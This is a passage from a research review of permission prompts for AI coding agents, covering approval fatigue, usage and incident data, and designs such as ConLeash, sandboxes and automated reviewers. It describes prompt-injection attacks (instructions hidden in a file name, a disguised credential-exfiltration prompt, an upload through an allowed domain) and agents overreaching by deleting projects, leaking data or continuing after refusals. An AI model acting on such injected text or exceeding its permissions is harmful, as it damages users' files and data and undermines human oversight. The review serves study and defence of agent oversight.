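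The program schedules more frequent checks when steps are less reliable. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every activity takes the same time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the program schedules checks after the second, third and fifth. It lets the fourth and fifth run together because they are fairly reliable and there is little work left to redo.

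The main experiment had 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks and 265 seconds with the single check, a reduction of 13.5%. Scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by about 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

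Each check also took 38% less time than a check at the end. People had fewer steps to review each time, though in other settings shorter checks could mean that people were reading less.

Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly people finished a task, but not whether they refused actions they should have refused. Their agent stopped for checks after doing the work, so participants could catch a wrong item in a shopping cart but could not prevent a leak or a payment. The study compared its schedule of checks only with a single check at the end, not with a prompt before every action. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

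As with the rule based on Herley's work, experience can justify checking less. The best schedule has fewer checks as an agent proves more reliable, provided its past success is a good guide to its next action.

### Changes over a session, and over months

Yan doesn't report, in the main text or the appendices, whether approvals rose as the simulated day went on. The results for individual actions allow a rough check, since three overreach requests came in the afternoon and three in the evening. Under per-action approval, participants approved 35% of the afternoon requests and 29% of the evening ones. The rates were 42% and 37% under automated review, and 61% and 60% for people who wrote rules. These rates show no sign of growing carelessness, but the evening requests were for different things, and posting travel plans in public may have seemed a worse idea than buying insurance. Eighteen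 prompts may also be too few to cause fatigue.

Hossain and colleagues recorded the order of the 12 requests and allowed for it in their analysis, but they don't report its effect either.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined changes in vigilance more closely, in an experiment on finished code. Thirty-six people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the rest, the fault was silent and the code passed the checks, although the researchers had warned participants that passing was no guarantee.

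Participants found and fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the last three. They probably improved because they learned from the results that they had missed something. This fits rational neglect, though practice may have contributed too.

The improvement in attention after a visible failure may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent faults that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

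Participants who missed a silent fault were usually still confident in the solution, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. Better programmers fixed more faults, but frequent users of AI agents did about as well as people who used them less. This suggests that long exposure to agents had not dulled their attention, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

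None of these experiments measured how people's approval of agent actions changes over days or weeks. The nearest evidence comes from records of code review, where people decide whether to accept finished changes to a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for up to seven months in 2025, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by AI coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

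Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation and argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would still inspect the code as closely. But comments are a weak measure of inspection, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, however carefully they looked. The companies also updated their agents during the year, and the researchers had no measure of whether the code improved. They tried to separate the effect of each reviewer's experience from that of the date, but this is hard because the two increase together. A follow-up analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), says the change in approval may be quite small.

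Reviewing code also differs from answering a permission prompt because the agent has finished its work and the reviewer can take hours to reply. The median delay grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

Testing whether people get worse at judging approval prompts over time would require a comparison group. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates the immediate effect of a decision aid from the additional effect of having used it before. For agents, researchers could give some people three weeks of prompts and others none, then show both groups the same mixture of safe requests and overreach. If the experienced group refused less overreach and no fewer safe requests, exposure would have weakened their ability to tell the two apart. Exposure could also improve that ability by teaching people what the agent's ordinary work looks like.

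## Usage records, incident reports and surveys of agent users

Anthropic reported in its March 2026 account of how it built auto mode that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite the figure alongside research on habituation to security warnings. The figure comes from real work rather than a staged task, but on its own it shows very little about how carefully people decide.

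### What the 93% figure covers

The 93% figure covers only requests that reached a user, so it leaves out actions that Claude Code or the user's own rules allow without a prompt. It also includes almost nothing from sessions in which the user has bypassed permissions.

Anthropic did not publish the number of users, the period covered, the trend over time, the approval rate for each type of request, or the share of requests that users should have refused. It also did not explain how it counted prompts that users abandoned by interrupting the agent. Any of these could change what the 93% figure means. For example, if one prompt in ten was for a deletion and the rest were for routine commands, users who approved 98% of routine commands and 48% of deletions would have the same overall approval rate as users who approved 93% of both.

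Anthropic describes approval fatigue first, then mentions that users accept 93% of prompts "anyway" when it compares manual approval with sandboxes and with no prompts at all. It doesn't derive inattention from the 93% figure. The company was introducing a replacement for manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that prompts protect people poorly.

The same account contains a hint that approval prompts sometimes work. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached during an employee's session. In each case, either the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases were of each kind. Those numbers would have roughly shown how often employees caught overreach, since they had presumably missed at least some of the actions flagged later, but they would still have left out mistakes that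 nobody noticed.

By August, Anthropic was reporting an approval rate of 97%. It doesn't compare this with its earlier figure. If it counted prompts the same way both times, the share refused had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%. But the models had changed, and some users had moved to auto mode, where they see few prompts. The approval rate would also rise if agents proposed fewer bad commands.

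It does contrast the 97% with the plans Claude presents for approval, which users reject 39% of the time, so Claude Code users are evidently willing to say no. However, a plan describes how the agent would carry out a whole task, and a user may reject it just to ask for a change, while a request to run `npm test` leaves little to disagree with. The two rates would therefore differ even if people read every prompt.

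### Broader rules and sessions without prompts

Anthropic has also published figures on how users avoid prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which in practice permit nearly as much. It isn't clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with rules, in which case about half did.

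The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This may be the third sign of decay, a move towards wider permissions, but Anthropic measured the growth by date, not by how many prompts each person had answered. A rule also stays in the settings until someone deletes it, so the share can rise even if people write new rules no faster than before.

62% of users had either bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. This includes anyone who did so even once, for a harmless command. More telling, 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Some of these sessions may have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic accepts the practice in its documentation, but the company doesn't report how many.

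### Approval and interruption as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that more experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent run without any manual approval. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of interactive sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%. Anthropic published the study in February, before it announced auto mode, so these users had not handed the decisions to a second model.

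More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise agents. Someone who approves each action can correct the agent at a prompt and rarely needs to interrupt it, while someone who lets it run has to step in when it goes wrong. The company also suggests that trust builds gradually, and figures from its own staff fit this. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Checking an agent less can be sensible if it makes fewer mistakes.

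However, the interruption rate could rise without anyone watching more closely. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions manually and 21% when the agent runs freely. If the share of turns in free-running sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though the rate for each kind of session stays the same. Such a large gap between the two rates seems unlikely, so the shift to free-running sessions may explain only part of the increase. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

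Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with permission. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Interrupting can stop a long rewrite that is going in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to stop a deletion.

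Users who had become less careful could produce the same records. A developer tired of prompts would turn them off but still interrupt when the agent visibly got stuck. To distinguish this from growing trust, researchers would need to know whether, given the same mistakes and settings, experienced users catch as many as beginners do, but the logs don't record which actions were mistakes.

Experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. A person who joined in late September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to let the agent run from their first week. Manual approval was the default, so part of the increase may also come from people discovering a setting they would have chosen earlier had they known about it.

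Much of what people let through probably carries little risk. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

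### Reviewers who change, and reviewers who don't

Records of code review avoid one of these problems because researchers can compare each person's early decisions with their later ones. The 400 reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues approved more of the agents' code overall as they gained experience, but individuals varied: 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% stayed the same. When the researchers modelled individual reviewers' decisions, experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that all the reviewers were responding to improvements in the agents at the same time.

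They emphasize that reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer comments on the code (a correlation of −0.56). They interpret this as less inspection, but comments are a weak guide to how carefully someone has read the code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* found that the style of reviewers' comments also drifts over time, in ways that simpler measures of wording miss. Neither finding shows whether reviewers missed more faults.

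### A dangerous command during a session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to find out how often people approve something they clearly shouldn't. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

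Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% caught it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far that people get worse at protecting themselves as they answer more prompts from an agent.

It has weaknesses, though. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the late group might include more people who click quickly and so reach more prompts. Anthropic also doesn't report the size of the late group. Nor does it report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't rule out that they只 became more reluctant to refuse anything. And the testers had little to lose, since the projects weren't theirs.

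Even the early figure of 17% is low compared with the roughly 60% of overreach that Yan's participants refused under per-action approval. However, Yan's participants read plain descriptions and encountered overreach often. Fatigue from the session can't explain most of the testers' failures, because most testers missed the command at the beginning too. They may have brought habits from earlier work with agents, or not understood what the command would do.

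Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval evidently doesn't prevent all serious harm. But flagged sessions aren't typical, and Anthropic doesn't say whether users approved the harmful actions at a prompt or a standing rule allowed them automatically.

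### What practitioners say about their own care

Salerno and colleagues asked people directly. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the results to design a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which left 107 for the questions about it. The answers overlap because people could choose more than one:

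| How practitioners say they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check writes, deletions and privilege changes more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

A third of the respondents reported the kind of decline that the usage logs can't identify. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because the answers were self-reported. Someone who no longer notices prompts may not know how many they have approved without reading.

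The answers also depend on the wording. Only 47.7% had said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said in response to another question that they paid close attention to permissions. Similarly, 73.0% of all 115 respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, while 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were taking the actions they claimed.

Interviewees gave several reasons for checking less. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent was "asking for similar permissions". This could be habituation, or a reasonable conclusion that the requests were safe. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, which is closer to rational neglect. A third said they had three hours to deliver something and decided not to read anything. A deadline can have that effect on someone's first day with an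 agent, so it isn't evidence of permission fatigue. One interviewee became more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents, as one would expect if people adjust their checking to the danger they perceive.

The 76.6% who check writes, deletions and privilege changes more closely may be dividing their attention sensibly. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the whole C drive, wants to know why a deletion is necessary and prefers to do it personally. If people save their effort for requests like this, approving `npm test` without reading it adds little risk. But they have to recognise the dangerous requests. Although 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, a person who means this could still approve a script that reads a password file.

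Refusing may also achieve less than people expect. After the same interviewee refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and carried on with the task. It may have found an acceptable alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. People who think an agent will get around a refusal have less reason to consider the request carefully.

All participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities. Over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. People with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. The researchers did not analyse the answers by seniority or by tool, so the survey can't show whether people who see more prompts become less careful.

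### Reports of lost and leaked files

Incident reports can show what happens when approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents and files from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO" ("you only live once") is a common nickname for running an agent without approval prompts. Most of the reports came from GitHub, and others came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The study excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

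Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe demonstrated attacks, and 83 describe flaws with no demonstrated impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its work.

They conclude that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Six involved both. Most of the 290 reports had other causes, either alongside user review or instead of it, such as a mistake by the model (168) or a failure of the software that runs its tool calls (218).

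Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports. In Anthropic's study of experience, between about 20% and just over 40% of sessions ran without manual approval, so 28% might be no more than one would expect if automatic approval made no difference. This comparison is crude, because only 97 of the reports concern Claude Code and an agent may do more work in a session without prompts. The risk can't be calculated from the reports alone, since they don't show how many sessions ended safely.

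Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval to decision fatigue, but some users had other reasons for giving up protection. One turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Others complained about prompts that should not have appeared. Several versions of Codex kept asking about file edits after users had chosen to stop the prompts. A fault in how Claude Code handled file paths made it ask again about commands that users had already allowed, which, according to the report, pushed people towards skipping permissions altogether.

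The security company Tenable reported one case with an uninformative prompt, in which an attack on GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, hid instructions in a file name. The instructions led Copilot to run a malicious `setup.py`, which sent files from the user's system to the attacker's server. The prompt for `python3 setup.py` looked routine and gave no sign that data would leave the computer.

Another report describes a Codex prompt that displayed only the part of the command before the first `&&`, so a user could read everything on the screen and still approve commands they hadn't seen. Neither case shows that people had become careless, since an attentive newcomer could have made the same decision.

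In another report, Claude repeatedly used `rm -rf` to delete a user's configuration files, and the user approved it each time without reading the prompt. The prompt showed the command, so reading it would probably have prevented the loss.

The collection also includes a case where the permission prompt worked. A user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the user refused. People have much less reason to report an accident that didn't happen, so there may have been many more such refusals.

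## Tests of designs that ask less often

A permission system that asks less often can leave users worse off if it allows harmful actions without asking. Yan's standing rules, for example, cut prompts by about 40%, but people who used them blocked less overreach. A good test should therefore measure how many prompts a design avoids, how many harmful actions it permits, how many useful ones it blocks and how much work it leaves to the user.

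Chrome's quiet prompts would not suit most agent requests, so a design that asks less often needs another way to handle them. Researchers and companies have tested four: reusing an earlier approval, predicting what the user would say, confining the agent so that it doesn't need to ask, and letting a model decide.

### Reusing an approval within limits

Many agents reach email, files and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The user can usually allow one call or always allow the tool. Always allowing a tool covers everything it can do, so someone who chooses this option for a search of one folder also approves searches of the whole computer.

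Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, a program that stores the limits of an approval along with the tool's name. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about prices:

1. The agent calls `fs.search`, a tool that searches files, with the argument `/project/sales/`.
2. A language model classifies the call by where the data comes from (a project folder), where it goes (the agent's working context), whether it is sensitive (no) and what the call does (it only reads).
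3. No stored rule covers the call, so ConLeash asks the user and offers several scopes, such as one file or the whole folder. The user allows the folder.
4. The agent searches the same folder again. The new rule covers this call, so it runs without a prompt.
5. The agent calls `fs.search` with the argument `/home/`. The tool is the same but the location is wider, so ConLeash asks again.

A rule covers a new call only if all four of these conditions hold:

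source(call) ≤ source(rule)
destination(call) ≤ destination(rule)
sensitivity(call) ⊆ sensitivity(rule)
effects(call) ⊆ effects(rule)

Here ≤ means "is no wider than". A file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer. The symbol ⊆ means the rule includes everything on the left. Permission to read and write therefore covers a call that only reads, but permission to read doesn't cover a deletion. If the most specific rules that cover a call disagree, ConLeash asks the user.

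ConLeash also lets users write bans in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". No later approval can override these bans. ConLeash tracks sensitive data from one call to the next, so if the agent compresses a sensitive file from `/home/` and tries to email the archive to an outsider, it blocks the email.

### How well ConLeash worked

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls that a language model generated from the descriptions of 13 real MCP servers. ConLeash let 98.3% of the harmless calls run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. However, the researchers determined the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure, so the test mainly shows that the language model classifies calls consistently. It gives little evidence of whether users would want to be asked at those points.

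The researchers then replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. By their definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls crossed a boundary the user had set, and ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5%). In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Permanently approving the whole tool would have let every crossing through. But if each detected crossing caused a prompt, the developers would have answered five or six per session, and the researchers don't report how many additional, unnecessary prompts there would have been.

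ConLeash is also slower than its headline figure. Comparing a call with the rules takes about 8 milliseconds, but a language model must first classify the call, which takes 4.7 seconds. For an agent that makes 200 calls, this adds up to about 16 minutes. The researchers expect that preparing and storing classifications in advance would remove most of the delay.

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash in sessions of about an hour. Each completed three tasks with it and three with ordinary prompts that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". The agent's actions were prerecorded, and in four of the six tasks some of them went beyond the request. In one, the agent emailed a project update to the right company and then sent confidential revenue figures to outsiders.

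With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under ordinary prompts. ConLeash's lasting permissions had limits, and they let 41.9% of tool calls run without a further prompt. The researchers give no comparable figure for ordinary prompts, where "Always Allow" also prevents later prompts, so the net reduction in prompts is unknown.

Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Participants felt more confident that the agent would stay within what they intended, and agreed more strongly that they could decide "quickly without much deliberation". Quick decisions can mean that the options are clear, which is welcome, or that people have stopped reading. The study would have been more informative if it had reported how often participants refused the steps that went too far.

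Participants also wrote 48 bans for three more tasks with a live agent, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to enforce.

### Predicting the user's answer

ConLeash can reuse an approval only for calls that the approval covers. A program that predicts the user's decisions could also answer kinds of requests the user has never seen.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's decisions about sharing data were regular enough to predict. They had 205 people in the US imagine training a personal assistant and answer 20 questions about sharing their data with tools such as a travel-booking service. Participants could tell the assistant to always share the data, never share it, or share or withhold it this time but ask again. In five of the questions, the assistant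 also requested data it didn't need.

People chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but only 22% of those about finance. Within a subject, many gave consistent answers, and people often agreed with one another. About 70% of pairs who had answered the same questions gave similar answers for at least 60% of the types of data.

The researchers used both patterns. They gave a language model a person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy. They added predictions from collaborative filtering, which shopping and film websites use to recommend what similar customers liked. They tested the combination on answers it had not been given.

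The predictor got 85.1% of the participants' answers right. A program that always shared the data would have scored 69%, the share of requests that participants granted. The predictor granted 15.2% of the requests that participants wanted to refuse and refused 14.8% of those they wanted to grant. In 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, it would share data against the person's wishes about 47 times.

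Most of this accuracy came from data about the individual person. Without any of the person's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always sharing. After the person answered one to four questions, it was right 77.7% of the time.

The predictor could also make only high-confidence decisions and leave the rest to the user. Its accuracy then rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests, so it would reduce prompts only modestly. Of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong and leave 741 to the user.

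These figures may overstate the predictor's accuracy, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. They left out cases where participants wanted to be asked again, which are probably the hardest to predict. The predictor also did poorly on some sensitive data, such as payment details, where it was right 59% of the time and wrongly refused most requests that people would have granted. The decisions were hypothetical and concerned sharing data, so the results may not apply to shell commands.

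A predictor also learns from people's careless decisions. Participants agreed to share data 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged that the task didn't need it. Some may not have minded, but a predictor can't distinguish indifference from carelessness. The problem would be worse with someone who approves 97% of an agent's prompts by reflex, because a program that approved everything would predict their answers with 97% accuracy without protecting them.

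### Confining the agent

Prediction still requires a decision about every request. A sandbox makes many of these decisions unnecessary because it prevents a command from doing serious damage outside a set area, whatever the command contains.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code with two limits. Commands can change files only in the folder where the agent is working, and they can connect only to approved internet domains. Both limits are necessary because an agent with free network access could leak passwords, and one that could change any file could remove the network limit. The limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so a developer has less need to know what `python3 setup.py` does before it runs.

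In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic gives no figures on whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully or how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary setup instructions but also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer would have seen no mismatch between the request and the action. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access, which a sandbox can impose, would have reliably prevented the leak.

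Codex has similar limits, and actions beyond them still require approval. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected internet destinations in advance, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have required the user's approval. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the same work would have caused without a sandbox, so the example doesn't measure a reduction in prompts. Many of the requests to leave the sandbox were for mundane actions, such as simple Python scripts and ordinary network calls.

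Someone has to configure the sandbox so that such work can continue. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own settings and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Users may respond by writing rules that are too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users let every command that began with `python` run outside the sandbox. One user had a rule that let Codex start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

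Permission to reach a domain can also allow more than the user expects. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its sandbox allowed api.anthropic.com. A security researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents through that address to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload complied with the sandbox's rule. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carry the session's own login token.

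### Error rates of automated review

A model can answer the remaining requests. In March, Anthropic reported that its classifier for auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Yan notes that *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, also found missed cases.

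Of the 720 requests in the example above, OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to step in only three times. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the reviewer isn't necessarily better than Anthropic's classifier.

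In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it had tested. But the professional testers in its study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so a model could outperform them and still approve many such commands. In March, Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

In auto mode, Claude also works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic usage data reported by the website Hyrax. Some of the difference may be due to people choosing auto mode for longer tasks.

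A reviewer can make better decisions if it sees what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives a reviewing model a short report of the effects. The report might show that a script read a password file and tried to contact an outside server. If the model refuses, Caper restores the project to its earlier state.

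The researchers tested Caper on 682 coding tasks in which an agent could easily cause harm. Without any approval, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Part of the gap between auto mode and Caper comes from the surrounding software, since Caper's figure was 10.0% when it ran inside Claude Code, as auto mode did. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, so the result for auto mode doesn't describe the product as Anthropic sells it.

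The safer designs reduced the share of tasks the agent completed without harm, from 57.4% when nothing required approval to 48.6% with Caper and 44.0% with auto mode.

In a second test, each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the code behind the command differed. Without a report of the command's effects, the reviewing model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The extra run added about half a second to each approved command.

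A report like this might also help people, but Wu, Chen and colleagues tested it only with models. A trial run has limits, because a command may behave differently the next time. A message sent during the trial can't be recalled, so the researchers turned the network off.

### The measurements side by side

The four designs have no common test, and the studies counted different things as harm. A call that crosses one of ConLeash's boundaries may be what the user wants, while Anthropic's 52 cases were all actions someone had judged to be overreach.

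| Design | Prompts avoided | Harmful or unwanted actions permitted | Useful actions blocked or questioned | Work left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConLeash | 41.9% of calls in the user study ran under an earlier approval | 4.5% of boundary crossings in real sessions | 1.7% of harmless calls in generated tests | Choosing a scope at each prompt and writing any bans |
| Prediction, answering everything | All | 15.2% of requests the person would refuse | 14.8% of requests the person would grant | Answering some questions first |
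| Prediction, answering only when confident | 25.9% | Overall error rate of 5.6% | Included in the 5.6% | Deciding the other 74.1% |
| Claude Code's sandbox | 84% | No published figure | No published figure | Configuring folders and domains, and answering the remaining prompts |
| Anthropic's classifier | No directly comparable figure | 17% of 52 real cases of overreach | 0.4% of ordinary actions | Dealing with mistaken blocks |
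| OpenAI's reviewer | 717 of 720 requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% of invented cases of overreach | 0.9% of real requests | Stepping in when the agent finds no alternative |

The sandbox and automated review have the best evidence for reducing prompts, and they work well together. The sandbox limits the damage from a command that nobody examined, and the reviewer handles requests to act outside the sandbox. But a reviewer that receives only these requests can't prevent harm inside the sandbox, such as the deletion of the user's project. ConLeash could help prevent such harm, because it can treat a deletion as a new kind of action even in a folder where the user has allowed reading.

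### What NoScript's permissions do differently

NoScript users face similar trade-offs, but two of its controls address problems that the agent designs don't solve. NoScript's temporary permissions expire when the browser closes. ConLeash has no way to express a limit such as "allow for today", so the agent's permission to search the sales folder can remain after it has answered the question about prices. If someone later puts staff salaries in that folder, the agent could read them without a prompt unless ConLeash recognised them as sensitive.

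NoScript's contextual policies limit a permission to one site. Claude Code can similarly limit a rule for an MCP tool to one project. Li and colleagues point out that this only controls where the agent is working when it uses the tool. ConLeash also restricts which files the tool can open. An agent could combine this restriction with an expiry date, but neither would help if an approved script's contents changed, as AppsFlyer's did.

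Mistakes also expire when permissions are temporary. If a NoScript user impatiently allows every script on a page temporarily, those permissions end at the next restart. A predictor would keep the same decision as evidence of what the user wants and could apply it to new requests. Learning only from decisions that users have had a chance to review would be safer but would give them more work.

The leak through Anthropic's own address closely resembles the flaw that Särud found in NoScript's default list in 2015. In both cases the owner of the domain was trustworthy, but strangers could use part of its service. Maone and Anthropic both responded by narrowing the permission.

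Consent is easier to interpret in NoScript because the user selects a named domain and a trust level. An automated reviewer has to infer consent from conversation and can misread a vague instruction as permission for something drastic. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) may not want it to overwrite the project's history on the server. Asking the user to confirm that step would clarify what they want, but it would add another prompt.
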